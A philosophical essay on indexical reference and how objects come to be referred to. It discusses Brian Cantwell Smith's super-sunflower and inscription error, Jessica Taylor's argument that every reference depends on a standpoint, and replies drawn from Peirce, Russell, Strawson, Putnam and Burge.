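Suppose a woman and a man face each other across a table, with the salt on her left and his right. She can reach for it by thinking only "on the left". But to predict which hand he will use, she has to distinguish her left from his. Campbell describes this as the difference between a simple notion, "to the left", and a relational one, "to my left", which has a counterpart for other people. She could instead imagine sitting in his chair and think simply "on the right", but then she would have to keep what she imagined separate from what she saw when she reached for the salt herself.

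An agent can plan some moves without representing itself. It can predict that whatever is on its left now will be in front of it after a left turn, and it can string many such predictions together. This method fails when the plan starts somewhere other than the agent's present view. Perry's lost hiker couldn't use his route until he recognised Gilmore Lake. A Z-lander choosing between a picnic at home and one in the next valley would have to keep track of the weather in each place separately. Ismael and Pollock's robot also needs to represent itself, because it has to learn from its own past attempts what it can do.

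Testimony causes trouble. Suppose a friend phones a Z-lander from a distant town and tells her "It is raining". If she treats this like rain she has seen herself, she will close her windows even if it is dry where she is. She could avoid the mistake by labelling weather elsewhere with a place name and leaving her own observations unlabelled. But if the radio then warns of a storm in Z-land, the label won't help unless she knows that she lives in Z-land.

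Chapman (1990) built Sonja, a successor to Pengi that can use instructions while it acts on what it sees. Instructions can be easier to use when the adviser and the player are watching the same screen, because an instruction about something on it needn't specify where either of them is.

An agent that can represent where it is doesn't always have to do so. Perry thinks that even well-travelled people often think about the weather as the Z-landers do. Someone who can name her town and find it on a map may still see rain and pick up an umbrella without thinking about where she is.

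## Brian Cantwell Smith on how objects come to be referred to

A Z-lander who sees rain needs no mental label for the place, and she needn't be thinking of any object either, since "It is raining" doesn't pick out a thing and describe it. But people mostly think about separate objects, such as shelves, bears and other people. In *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), Brian Cantwell Smith tries to explain how there come to be objects to refer to and subjects who refer to them, without assuming either.

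Smith came to this question from computing. He spent much of the 1980s on a theory of symbols, models, simulations and other kinds of representation, and tried to keep it independent of any theory about what there is to represent. This failed, as he described in a 2002 reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which Corazzon's *Brian Cantwell Smith On the Origins of Objects* reprints in part. Small changes in how he divided a domain into objects, properties and relations greatly changed how he classified representations of it. He came to think that one can't say whether something is an object without asking whether some subject treats it as one.

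Smith had trouble saying what counts as the same object even for numbers. David Chapman, the co-author of Pengi, explains why in a comment on Keer's *The middle distance* (2019). In the programming language Lisp, one equality test treats the integer 0 and the decimal 0.0 as the same, and another treats them as different. Two copies of 0.0 at different memory addresses can also count as two objects, and the contents of one address may be both in the computer's main memory and on its disk. Which differences matter depends on what the programmer is doing. Holliday, in *New Philosophy for a New Millennium*, quotes Smith's conclusion that if arithmetic is this complicated, treating objects as having fixed identities regardless of anyone's purposes will be even less adequate elsewhere.

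The problem also affects causal theories of reference. *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux* (Toribio 1999) quotes Smith's example that when we look out of the window we see a tree, not a leafy, barked surface or a pattern of electromagnetic radiation. The tree, its surface and the light are all links in the causal chain that ends in our eyes, so a theory that only traces the chain backwards doesn't explain why the experience is about the tree.

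### Reading back what one has put in

Smith thinks theorists often overlook this problem because they make what he calls an *inscription error*. They impose on a computational system their own assumptions about what exists, then read those assumptions or their consequences back off the system as if they had discovered them there. He later preferred to call this error "pre-emptive registration".

Ross (2023), in *A flexible, sloppy blob?*, illustrates the error with face recognition. A program might build its own concept of a face from patterns of colour, contrast and shadow. According to Ross, most working programs don't do this, because their designers wired in constraints that force the concept on them. People still say that such a program "responds to faces", although only the user has a concept of a face. Toribio's example is AM, Douglas Lenat's mathematics program. AM was very successful,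 but Lenat later conceded that this was mainly because of the mathematical knowledge already implicit in Lisp, the language he had used.

Theorists usually have to start with some assumptions about what there is. As Holliday explains, the error is failing to recognise that the result depends on them. Smith's *principle of irreduction* therefore gives no assumption a privileged place in advance. Anyone who relies on one must be able to say where it came from, what is lost by adopting it, and how it came to be applied to the case at hand. For instance, a theorist who borrows the notion of an object from everyday life should be able to say what it leaves out and why it should still work for the inside of a computer.

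This is a useful warning about claims that part of a world model refers to something. In Li and his co-authors' vacuum cleaner, the function that reads a floor-plan position off the network's state would show that the network has information about where the robot is. But the researchers chose the floor plan, and another function might read the distance to the nearest wall off the same state. Neither function would show whether the state refers to a place in the room, a distance from the robot, or anything at all.

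The error can also mislead people in the other direction. Someone who concluded from the label "the-bee-I-am-attacking" that Pengi had a concept of itself would be attributing to a set of logic gates a concept that appears only in Agre's English.

### A world with no individuals in it

Smith begins his own account by separating two features of ordinary objects. Something has *particularity* if it is located somewhere, like last night's bottle of wine, or if it happens, like yesterday's cup final. *Individuality* is what lets us say that something is one thing, or that two things are two. He thinks the world can have particularity without individuality. When it rains, something happens at a definite place, but there need not be an answer to how many rains there are. Similarly, when the Count of Monte Cristo is thrown into the sea in a sack, he experiences the sea without marking it off as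 an individual.

According to Smith, physics gives us only particularity. It describes forces and fields that have values at every location, but nothing in those values marks the edge of a table. Ross points out that this argument doesn't rely on quantum theory, since Smith thinks classical physics already lacks individuals. Physicists do talk about objects, but Smith regards these objects as tools for calculation.

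In his reply to Dennett, Smith suggests this may be true of science in general. When an amoeba splits, it makes no difference to biology whether one amoeba has died and two have been born, or whether one of the two is the original. His other example is an old redwood he owned, which had clumps of shoots around its base, some of them fifty feet high. He wrote that science has no answer to how many redwoods there are, and doesn't need one.

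Dennett asked why we shouldn't just assume particles, tables and mountains, as science does. Smith answers that this would make a theory of representation circular. If something is an object partly because subjects represent it as one, we can't assume objects when we explain how anyone represents anything.

### What Smith means by "deictic"

Smith applies the word "deictic", used earlier to describe Pengi's representations, to the world itself. He writes that the world is full of "particular, deictic flux", and Toribio reports that, for Smith, the fields physics can support are located, embodied, continuous and deictic. He uses "flux" because the world has no boundaries until something registers them.

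Smith assigns the laws of physics, along with numbers and sets, to a realm of abstract and universal things, and the forces and fields they govern to a realm of complete particularity. He adds that "nothing non-particular is itself governed by physical law", so a law of gravity, for example, applies to falling stones but is not itself subject to gravity.

Ross explains how Smith connects the two realms. On his reading, what distinguishes physical generalisations from purely mathematical ones is that we understand them partly through deictic conventions, which let users attach them to particular pieces of matter from their own frames of reference. Take the equation for how heat spreads along a metal bar, where T is temperature, t is time, x is distance along the bar, and α is a constant that depends on the metal:

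- ∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

A mathematician can solve this equation without thinking about any bar, but a physicist who wants to predict the temperature of the bar on her bench also has to settle which bar she means, which end counts as x = 0, and when to start the clock. The equation doesn't specify any of these, so at some point she has to rely on something like "this end" and "now".

This is a claim about how people understand and apply laws. It doesn't make the equation indexical in Kaplan's sense, since a physicist with a different bar in another city uses the same equation. Smith does go further than the example. Ross reports that Smith finds the idea of a completely disconnected representation incoherent, even in fundamental physics, and Smith calls the grounding of his own metaphysics "to a degree ineliminably first-person". But getting from there to the claim that everything a physicist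 refers to is fixed from her position takes a further argument, which Taylor tried to supply in 2020.

### Behind the redwood

In a world of pure flux, nobody refers to anything. Smith's explanation of how reference could begin starts from the fact that most things have little effect on most other things. People can play loud jazz in Helsinki without disturbing the Trappists in Montana. He calls this looseness *flex* or *slop*. Ross adds that it can be uneven. The price of pizza in Cork has no effect on prices in Cape Town, but the price of very expensive seaside houses in Cork affects the price of similar houses in Cape Town.

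Smith compares our world with two imaginary ones. In one, everything is part of a single set of interlocking gears, so nothing can move unless everything else does. In the other, as Keer describes it, particles drift through a void and never interact. Neither world could contain representations, because nothing in either one ever goes from being in contact with something to being out of contact with it. Representation is possible only in what Smith calls the *middle distance*, between full contact and full separation.

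His best-known example is an imaginary plant, the *super-sunflower*. Suppose that ordinary sunflowers turn to follow the sun, but stop or droop when it goes behind a redwood, and take time to find it again when it comes out. A super-sunflower keeps turning at about a quarter of a degree per minute while the sun is hidden. In forty minutes the sun moves about ten degrees, and the super-sunflower is pointing almost straight at it when it reappears.

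While the sun is in view, its light drives both the ordinary sunflower and the super-sunflower, much as heat bends the metal strip in a thermostat. Smith thinks we can explain this without appealing to representation. When the sun is behind the tree, its light no longer directs the super-sunflower, but the plant stays coordinated with the sun. Smith calls this continued coordination *non-effective tracking* and considers it the forerunner of semantics.

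The plant can now also be wrong. If it turned 10% too fast, it would be off by a degree after forty minutes. The sun's motion doesn't correct for this, so any adjustment has to happen in the plant. Smith calls the plant an *s-region* and the sun an *o-region* because he doesn't yet want to assume that they are a subject and an object.

Real computers have a similar arrangement. Suppose a computer stores a 32-bit word containing nineteen 1s, together with a 6-bit check code, 010011, which is nineteen in binary. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in the word, the word will contain eighteen or twenty 1s, but the code will still be nineteen, and the mismatch will reveal the error. The code would be useless if it changed at random or whenever the word did.

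These examples make it hard to treat Smith's account as a simple causal theory of reference. The super-sunflower's behaviour matters most when the sun isn't directing it. The plant is in contact with the sun before and after, and its mechanism has a causal history, but whether it turns correctly depends on where the sun is now. If reference starts this way, we can't work out what something refers to just by finding whatever is acting on it.

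### Holding one thing steady

Keer remarks that the check code and the super-sunflower are only one step up from the thermostat, and Smith agrees that they are too simple to have genuine content. The super-sunflower *compensates* for its separation from the sun but doesn't *exploit* it, so it does nothing to pick the sun out as an object. To pick out an object, an s-region would have to "push the relational stability out onto the world".

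Keer found this passage opaque. A reader of her post, who writes as anders, suggested the example of someone who sees fish in a stream, goes home for a rod and bait, asks a friend to heat the pan, and comes back to catch the fish. These actions make sense only if there are fish that stay in the stream while nobody is watching, not as a response to a flash of silver. Chapman thought the example was right and added that an object has to remain the same object over time. Smith himself uses the image of an acrobat who dances around a stage and has to keep turning a torch to hold its beam on one spot.

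A robot that can measure its distance from a poster at the end of a corridor has a simpler version of the acrobat's problem. The poster is at position p and the robot is at position x₍t₎ at time t, so the distance it measures is

- d₍t₎ = p − x₍t₎

Suppose the robot measures 5 metres, then 3, then 4. It could store these as three unrelated facts about what is ahead. But if it treats them as distances to one poster that hasn't moved, it has to conclude that it went forward two metres and then back one, so it also gets a record of its own path. Smith thinks that the subject first emerges in a similar way, as "a long-term integral or aggregate of that which it must compensate for".

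This is why he thinks a thing becomes one object only through work that someone does from a particular position. The robot's corrections depend on where it has been, and a robot in the opposite doorway would have to make different ones. But if both robots succeed, they can agree on p, which mentions neither of them. So the work has to start from a position, but its result can be allocentric. Pengi is the reverse case, because its descriptions are egocentric but it can't tell when one bee has replaced another.

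Smith uses *registration* as his general word for taking some part of the world to be a certain way. It includes perceiving things and thinking about absent ones, and one can register a feature, such as rain, without registering an object. The commentators differ over how much it covers. Ross treats registrations as forerunners of full representation, while Toribio says that registration includes every aspect of intentionality, the "aboutness" of mental states. Smith later described registration as finding the world intelligible, conceptualising it and categorising it, which fits Toribio's reading better.

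An s-region can't stabilise just any patch of the flux and register it as an object, because the world resists some ways of dividing it up. Smith takes it as a brute fact that other ways succeed. People also rarely register objects alone. Instruments, documents and social practices help to stabilise a star or an electron as an object, and a whole language community can share the responsibility for doing so. In his reply to Dennett, Smith adds that an abstraction's success depends on the norms of the project it belongs to.

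In Smith's words, "reference is achieved", and achieving it is part of what makes something a thing at all. He therefore denies that the objects were already there before anyone referred to them. This is stronger than the reference claim because it makes a subject's position affect which things there are to refer to. But it gives position less importance, because an agent's projects, its community and the resistance of the world also help to determine what it refers to.

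### Has Smith assumed what he set out to explain?

Toribio thinks that Smith asks the right question but fails to meet his own demand, which was to explain the division between subject and object without assuming it. Smith's account begins with an s-region and an o-region, which look very much like the same division under new names. Smith tells readers to treat the terms as a temporary aid. Toribio replies that readers have to wait until the last chapter for Smith to do without them, and that even there it isn't clear that he has explained how subjects and objects emerge. Smith's appeal to communities and their practices has a similar problem, since a community already consists of separate people.

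Toribio supports her point with a comparison from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time. An *attractor* is a state, or a pattern of states, that a system settles into. For example, a pendulum with friction ends up hanging at rest, but we can state this only after choosing to describe the pendulum by its angle and speed. If objects emerge from the flux as attractors do, somebody must first have fixed the dimensions along which the flux can vary. A cognitive scientist can choose these dimensions, but she argues that Smith's principle forbids him from doing so.

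Smith's principle is less strict than this suggests. It allows an assumption if one can say where it came from and what was given up for it, and Toribio grants that Smith tries to do this for the two regions. Ross describes Smith's strategy as scaffolding. Smith first explains how objects could arise in a world governed by physics, then takes the physics away and extends the explanation by analogy. But as Ross notes, there are no agreed laws of metaphysics to replace physics, so the final account is metaphorical. Smith wrote in his conclusion that he had "barely scratched the surface of a positive proposal". Toribio's criticism therefore seems fair as a criticism of the metaphysics.

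It matters less for a theory of agents, where we can take physics, redwoods and suns for granted and ask how one thing in such a world comes to refer to another. The super-sunflower still helps to answer that question. Toribio thinks some of Smith's views about knowledge may survive for a similar reason. But she complains that he says little about how people reason with concepts, and giving up the metaphysics doesn't fix that. If someone reasons that John is near the bear, that John is unarmed, and so that an unarmed man is near the bear, "John" has to stand for the same man throughout. Toribio doubts that objects that constantly need stabilising would stay fixed for long enough.

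Ross is sympathetic to Smith but thinks Smith's metaphysics serves only to remind designers not to commit an AI system to particular objects in advance. He also compares Smith with Terence Horgan and Matjaž Potrč, who argue from vagueness that the world contains no ready-made tables or wombats. Such things have blurred boundaries, and Horgan and Potrč think nothing independent of our minds could be blurred. They still count "The wombat is native to Australia" as true, because the world is structured in a way that justifies asserting it. They don't appeal to the speaker's position in this argument, so one can deny that the world comes divided into objects without accepting that all reference is fixed from a position.

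### Objects that matter to a system

Smith returned to objects in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argued that AI researchers had taken for granted the division of the world into discrete, intelligible objects of everyday size, when they needed to explain it. He called this division "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise on top of which intelligence runs".

Smith also set conditions for registering an object as an object that the super-sunflower couldn't meet. There must be a difference between right and wrong for the system, the difference must matter to it, and it must take itself to be a knower. An external observer can say that a super-sunflower has turned too far, but the error doesn't matter to the plant, even if it affects its chances of survival. Smith called the calculating power of existing computers *reckoning* and contrasted it with *judgment*, a kind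 of deliberation that involves ethical commitment and responsible action. He thought that neither deep learning nor any other approach proposed at the time would lead to genuine intelligence.

After Smith's death, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell defended this view in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. She accepts that AI systems have won gold medals in mathematics competitions and written complex code, but counts this as reckoning. She argues that large language models are "handed the world on a silver platter" because they learn from text in which people have already registered it. She says that, in her view, these models can talk about themselves but have no self for which anything is at stake.

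Learning from human text doesn't show that a system can't register anything for itself. Children also inherit many of their objects from their culture, as Dennett had pointed out about people in general, and Smith's own account gives communities a large role in registration. The requirement that things matter to the system is harder to assess, because success at a task could always count as more reckoning. Mitchell's examples also don't show that a world model, in the sense used here, has to meet this requirement. Our robot on the ring could predict its sensor reading after the next move, and correct its position estimate when the prediction failed, without caring whether it was right.

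## The argument that every reference is causally indexical

Smith pointed out that a physicist who applies the heat equation to the bar on her bench has to rely at some point on something like "this end" and "now". In her post *Puzzles for Physicalists* (2020), Jessica Taylor argues much more generally that every reference depends on a standpoint, even one that looks as objective as a set of coordinates.

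One way to get rid of indexicals is to treat them as shorthand. "My phone" would be short for "the phone belonging to Jessica Taylor", and "the dog over there" for "the dog at latitude 37.856570, longitude −122.284176". If every indexical had an expansion like this, a complete description of the world wouldn't need any. Taylor objects that the expansions may still not single out one phone or one dog. In a very large universe there could be a twin of the Earth, with a dog at the same latitude and longitude. We could specify which planet we meant, but hardly anyone does, and people still talk about particular dogs without difficulty.

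Laid out in steps, her argument is roughly this:

1. Even after we expand an indexical into a name or a set of coordinates, the result may fit more than one thing in the universe.
2. People refer successfully with such expressions without making sure that they fit only one thing.
3. So successful reference doesn't depend on an expression's fitting only one thing in the universe.
4. A reference is effective only if it connects with what its user observes and does. Physical causes act locally, so this connection has to run through the space and time around the user.
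5. So people resolve even apparently objective references from where they stand.
6. "The physical world" is a reference too, so it picks out what it does from some standpoint.

Taylor doesn't conclude that physicalism is false, only that puzzles of this kind are hard enough to unsettle many versions of it.

She compares reference with the way computers find one another. Computers on the internet have numerical addresses, but the address 127.0.0.1 always stands for the computer that is using it. A program can use it to reach files on its own machine, with or without an internet connection. The advantage of this address is that the computer needs no outside help to find the right machine. It is no shorter than other addresses of the same type, which all take 32 bits.

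The comparison also shows an ambiguity in the argument, which could mean that a user's position affects the causal route to a thing or that it affects which thing the user refers to. When computers in Oslo and Lima send messages to the same ordinary public address, the messages take different routes but arrive at the same machine. When they send messages to 127.0.0.1, the destinations differ as well, because each computer reaches itself. Any causal link between a user and a thing has one end where the user is, so the need for local connections shows only that position affects the route. Position affects what the user refers to only if someone elsewhere would have reached something different.

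Even a public address can depend on position in this stronger way. If engineers on Mars built their own internet, with no link to ours, and reused our addresses, the same address would reach one machine from Earth and another from Mars. What Taylor's coordinates refer to likewise depends on which planet the user is on. Anyone on Earth who looks up 37.856570, −122.284176 finds the same spot, but on the twin Earth the same numbers lead to a different dog.

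### Peirce, Russell and Strawson

Versions of this argument are much older than computer networks. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, to whom Kaplan credited the word "indexical", distinguished signs by how they stand for their objects. *Peirce on the Index and Indexical Reference* (Atkin, 2005) gives examples of three kinds. A colour sample is an icon of the paint on a car because it resembles the paint. A red traffic light is a symbol because it means "stop" by convention. Smoke is an index of fire because fire physically produces it. An index directs attention to an individual thing without describing it. Peirce wrote that it "asserts nothing; it only says 'There!'" (quoted in *Index fever*, Coyne, 2017).

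Peirce thought that nobody could state a matter of fact without an index. His reason, which Sebeok quotes in *A Sign is Just a Sign*, was that something has to show whether the speaker means the real universe or a fictional one. "There was a dog on the bridge" could be the first line of a novel, and adding detail about the dog wouldn't show whether it was. But Peirce's indices don't all work by causation. Atkin mentions the Pole Star, which is an index of north although neither causes the other. Peirce also allowed that one sign could have several aspects, so a sign with an indexical aspect may still signify largely by resemblance or convention.

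Bertrand Russell changed his mind about whether science needs words like "I", "this", "here" and "now", which he called *egocentric particulars*. In 1940 he claimed that they were "not needed in any part of the description of the world", but by 1948 he thought we couldn't do without them. Janet Farrell Smith (1984), in *Russell on Indexicals and Scientific Knowledge*, reconstructs his reasons. Russell imagined calling "Here I am" to a friend in the dark. He could replace this with the statement that at a certain time B.R. was at a certain longitude and latitude, and competent people would agree on the figures. But coordinates give a position relative to an origin and axes. We can describe the origin of one system by its coordinates in another, but that system needs an origin too. To end the regress, Russell thought, somebody has to identify a place without using coordinates, by saying something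 like "This is the origin".

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that Russell had confused using a language with learning it. People may need someone to point things out before they understand talk of coordinates, he argued, but afterwards they can manage without it. Janet Farrell Smith replies that Russell's argument isn't about learning, because people who already know what a coordinate system is still have to settle which one they are using. She admits that many scientists would find it preposterous that they need the word "this" to do so. A navigator can measure her longitude from Greenwich without ever pointing at it, but somebody had to tie the zero line to a particular place, and she relies on that decision much as a speaker relies on whoever first gave a person his name.

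Russell thought all of this was compatible with objective science. In *Mr Strawson on referring*, he said a scientific account of the world should reduce the egocentric element to a minimum. He didn't think it could disappear, because the meanings of empirical words ultimately depend on experience. But he added that people can use egocentric words to describe something that isn't egocentric, and that this makes a common language possible.

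P. F. Strawson, whom Russell's title names, had his own argument, which applies to descriptions of every kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, his *Individuals* (1959) is partly about how we direct our thoughts and speech onto things in the world. As Bayne (2005) explains in *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound*, any description of a dog, however detailed, could fit two dogs, because another region of the universe might match ours. Strawson's solution is to start from something that speaker and hearer can both perceive and pick out by pointing. This gives them a common reference point and common directions in space, so they can in principle describe anything else by its unique relation to that point.

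*Transcendental response* (2022), a course handout on Strawson, uses Gustav Mahler as an example. The description "the Austrian composer who was married to Alma and died in 1911" would also fit a man in a distant duplicate of Austria, but "the composer of that music now playing" fits only the man who wrote the music in the room, even if his double wrote an identical symphony.

### How long would a unique address be?

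Taylor also suggests that globally unique references would be unwieldy, since the number of bits needed to specify a place grows with the logarithm of the space. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number, so

- bits needed = log₂(number of places).

The table gives the cost of some addresses, taking the radius of the observable universe as 4.4 × 10²⁶ metres.

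| What the address singles out | Number of possibilities | Bits, rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| A square metre of the Earth's surface | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ | 49 |
| A latitude and longitude to six decimal places, as in Taylor's example | 6.5 × 10¹⁶ | 56 |
| A cubic metre of the observable universe | 3.6 × 10⁸⁰ | 268 |
| A cubic metre of the observable universe in one particular second since the Big Bang | 1.6 × 10⁹⁸ | 327 |

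Even 268 bits take up only as much memory as 34 letters of plain text. As Taylor mentions, the length of an address grows with the logarithm of the volume, so doubling the volume adds only one bit. If space were 10¹⁰⁰ times larger than the part we can observe, an address would need another 333 bits. No fixed length would be enough for every place in an infinite universe, but most agents have little to do with most places in it. The memory that long addresses take up is therefore a weak reason to think that reference depends on a standpoint.

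These figures, however, assume a numbering of the cubic metres, without which a string of 268 bits doesn't pick out any place. Two civilisations that started counting from different origins would take the same string to mean different places. So would the inhabitants of Earth and its twin, even if both followed the same written instructions about where to start. The argument therefore depends on duplicates and on how a coordinate system gets its origin, as it did for Strawson and Russell.

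### What the duplicates show

Step 3 of the argument doesn't follow from step 2. People don't check that their references are unique, but the references may still have to be unique to work. For example, someone can dial a friend's number without checking that nobody else has it, but the call reaches the friend only because the telephone company gave the number to one person.

One can fill the gap with a method that Pepp finds in Kripke's work on names (*Towards a Sensible Bifurcationism*). The method starts with a case where someone refers to a thing although nothing she believes singles it out. Something other than her beliefs must then determine what she refers to, and one can ask whether it is also present in ordinary cases.

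Suppose that the twin Earth really exists and has its own copy of the dog. Taylor was still talking about the dog on her own street when she made her remark about the dog over there, and it would be odd to say that the remark had been ambiguous all along or that she had failed to refer to anything. The twin dog fits the same general description and has the same coordinates on its own planet, so her reference must depend on some connection with the dog on her own planet, which she has whether or not the twin exists.

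This is a better argument than the one from unchecked uniqueness, and it requires only that duplicates be possible. But Pepp points out that a person can think about something on two grounds at once. If the twin doesn't exist, Taylor may refer to her dog both through a causal connection and because her description happens to fit only that dog. The argument then shows that unique description isn't necessary for reference, though it could still be sufficient.

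Pepp's comparison with photography helps to explain what the connection does. A photographer believes that her picture is of the tallest person in Sweden, but it is of that person's twin, who is a centimetre shorter. Whose picture it is depends on who was in front of the camera, not on what she believes. Another photographer across the street could have photographed the same twin from behind, so two cameras in different places can record the same person even though each photograph depends on its camera's position.

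Position alone isn't enough, though. In another of the handout's examples, somebody hears a badly garbled performance of Mahler's Sixth Symphony and says that Mahler composed the Sixth, "which is that music now playing". Suppose the garbled version happens to match a piece by someone else. The speaker still seems to be talking about Mahler's symphony, because of what he knows about it. Smith's example of the tree outside the window raises a similar problem.

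### Reference by description

One objection is that a unique description could be sufficient for reference, a possibility that the argument from duplicates leaves open. Pepp uses "bifurcationism" for the widely held view that people think about particular things in two ways. In some cases, a thought is about a thing because that thing alone satisfies a condition that the thinker believes exactly one thing satisfies. In other cases, another relation, such as perception, connects the thinker to the thing. If I believe that exactly one person is the most recent common ancestor of everyone now living, I can apparently think about that person and wonder how hard their life was, although I have never seen them or heard their name.

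Many of these descriptions rely on the thinker's position. "The cat in my garden" refers to the thinker, and "everyone now living" refers to the present. Replacing "my garden" with another description doesn't help if that description also depends on a perspective. Pepp concludes that some thoughts about particular things can't depend on those things fitting a description. Perhaps only thoughts about oneself are like this, which would suit Lewis's view that all belief consists in ascribing properties to oneself. A thinker could then think about everything else through descriptions of how it relates to her.

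This supports the idea that reference starts from the agent, but it doesn't show that causal links determine what the agent refers to. In the case of the common ancestor, my position determines which people count as alive now. The facts of ancestry then determine who their common ancestor is, even if no information about that particular person has reached me.

Some descriptions contain no indexicals or names. Strawson discusses "the first dog born at sea", which seems to pick out one dog from the history of the universe, provided that two weren't born at the same moment. As Bayne reports, Strawson answers that if speakers couldn't connect such a dog with their shared surroundings, they would have no grounds except general probability for believing that it existed. They could add details to reduce the risk that two dogs tie, but this would increase the risk that no dog fits. This is a fair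 point about knowledge, but it doesn't show that the description fails to refer if exactly one dog fits it.

Some philosophers deny that a thought like this is about a particular thing. Kent Bach says that we can't yet think about the first child born in the twenty-second century the way we think about people we know, because we have no suitable connection with that child. On his view, the thought is just the general one that some child will be born first. Pepp has some sympathy with this position. If Bach is right, purely general descriptions aren't counterexamples to the claim that every reference is causally indexical, but the claim is also less surprising, because its defender has decided not to count those descriptions as references.

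Descriptivists have two other replies. One is that a speaker can borrow descriptions from her community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reference attributes a view like this to Strawson, in which someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can rely on what experts believe about him. This helps explain how ignorant speakers can refer to Feynman, but not how they refer to him rather than to a duplicate, because everything the experts could say about him in general terms would also be true of the duplicate.

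The other reply is that speakers implicitly grasp whatever condition makes a name refer to someone, perhaps that he is the person at the start of the chain of speakers leading to this use of the name. This description rules out the twin, but the words "this use" make it indexical. Pepp also doubts that the speaker's grasp of the condition helps determine whom the name refers to. A photographer may know what makes a picture a picture of someone, but her knowledge doesn't make it a picture of that person.

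### Water here and water there

Taylor's claim covers references to kinds of thing as well as to individuals. The best-known argument about kinds comes from Putnam's story of Oscar and his double, who lives on a planet whose oceans contain XYZ instead of H₂O. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam concluded that "water" has an unnoticed indexical component, because it refers to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff we call "water" around here. The word therefore refers to different liquids on the two planets.

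In *Other Bodies* (1982), the philosopher Tyler Burge denied that "water" is an indexical. If it meant "the liquid around here", its referent would change when a speaker travels, as the referent of "here" does. Suppose Oscar lands on the other planet, sees a lake full of XYZ and says "There's water". On the indexical reading, he would be right as soon as he arrived. But he seems to have made a mistake, which a chemist could correct. According to Burge, the people of the two planets use words with different meanings because they live among different liquids.

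Burge seems to be right about the word. But on his account, its referent still depends on which liquid the speaker's community has been in contact with, and that is enough to make the reference causally indexical as defined here. Similarly, a public address on one of two unconnected networks reaches the same machine as a user moves around, but somebody who had grown up on the other network would have reached a different machine with the same address.

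Taylor uses the same story to make a point about physics. Long before chemistry, people knew about water through drinking it and washing in it. They couldn't have defined it as H₂O, and if chemists had found XYZ in the rivers, they would have defined water as XYZ. A reader of her post replied that one can express this uncertainty in chemical terms. If the H₂O theory is true, the bottle contains H₂O, and if the XYZ theory is true, it contains XYZ. "The bottle contains water" is a quicker way of saying so. Taylor asked what the H₂O theory would be true *of*. It has to be true of the stuff people already called water, and before chemistry they could identify that stuff only through their dealings with it.

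Her reply works for liquids that people discovered before they could analyse them, but it is less clear that it works for a substance that chemists design on paper. They can state its formula and predict its boiling point before anyone has made it. They learned what "carbon" means from contact with carbon, or from people who had such contact, but there is no causal route from the new substance to them. Its structure determines what they are referring to.

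### Laws, numbers and classes

Taylor considers the objection that the laws of physics are free of any standpoint because they hold everywhere, and gives two replies. First, this would make only the laws independent of standpoint, not the things they describe. Second, the objection leaves out virtual standpoints. Someone who lived inside a computer simulation and did experiments there would discover the simulation's laws, and she would mean those laws by "the laws of physics", while we mean ours.

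This gives position some role even in references to laws. Similarly, Peirce thought that a speaker has to show which universe she means, and Lewis treated "actual" as an indexical that refers to the speaker's own world. But the point about position applies to the phrase "the laws of physics" more than to any particular law. A physicist in the simulation who wrote down one of our equations as mathematics would be writing about the same mathematical relation that we do. She would be wrong only if she claimed that it held in her surroundings.

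Numbers are harder for the argument to accommodate, because they have no location and don't cause anything. Suppose that engineers in two distant galaxies, who have never had any contact, build adding machines. Each machine has a state that stands for the number seven because of how the machine reaches that state when counting and uses it when adding. We could swap the machines without changing which number either state stood for. Each machine's causal history explains how it came to exist, but no causal link to the number makes its state stand for seven rather than eight.

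Another reader objected that Taylor hadn't shown that references to classes are indexical. She answered that a reference to a class can be meaningful to an agent only if it is related to the agent, for example through what the agent observes or does. That may be so, but an agent's position can affect how it uses a reference without affecting what it refers to. Two agents can each relate the number seven to their own activities and still refer to the same number, wherever they are.

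Peirce's theory doesn't help her much. He grouped quantifiers, words like "every" and "some", with pronouns and so with indices, as Sebeok notes. But Atkin explains that the object of an index must be an individual, or a collection treated as one. Even if every general statement contains an index to show which universe it is about, it doesn't follow that each general term in it is also an index.

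### Creatures in a grid

One reader of Taylor's post thought the question was mistaken, because reference is a special case of communication. On this view, a speaker chooses words by modelling how an audience will interpret them, and she refers to whatever the words would direct that audience to. Words have no "aboutness" of their own for philosophers to explain. Taylor replied that this doesn't change much, because whether an act of communication is useful also depends on the standpoint of the people involved. The view also explains little about an agent with no audience, such as the robot on the ring, which used "cell 2" to predict its next sensor reading.

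A deeper objection uses the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game is played on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on only if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on only if exactly three are. The reader asks us to imagine a grid so large that intelligent creatures have evolved in it. An outside observer could watch them communicate, model their surroundings and refer to things, and could explain all of it by the rules of the game. If some of the creatures announced that indexicality was fundamental to their world, the observer would know they were confused. The reader asks why we should think our own case is any different.

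Suppose that two of these creatures live far apart, and that each gives a certain signal when it detects a nearby glider, a small pattern that moves across the grid. The observer might find that one rule covers them both:

- a signal sent from (x, y) at time t refers to the glider nearest to (x, y) at time t.

The rule specifies, without using an indexical, how reference depends on position. It would still assign each creature its own glider if one half of the grid were an exact copy of the other. So the reference claim could be true of every creature in the grid, and the observer could explain why without adding anything to the rules of the game.

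Taylor answers that the observer sees only a grid of cells changing state, not creatures or references. To find references in the grid, he has to match patterns of cells with a notion of reference he already has from using it himself. She accepts that she is special compared with the creatures, but only in what she calls a tautological way, since she is here and now and they aren't. If they adopted her philosophy, they would have to say the same about themselves, and they would regard her as someone they could know about only very indirectly.

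She then concedes that once the observer and the creatures have each understood their own perspectives, they may want a joint map that represents both, and that it shouldn't treat anyone as special unless there is some important asymmetry between them. Her own model would still treat her as special in one respect, because its data came through her senses. Peirce had similarly thought that inquiry would tend towards conclusions "independent of the particular stand-points" from which people began.

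Taylor's position therefore doesn't support the format claim. She thinks agents start from their own standpoints and need them for their words to refer, but can still produce a neutral map. This is close to Russell's view that we can use egocentric words to describe something that isn't egocentric.

### From reference to reality

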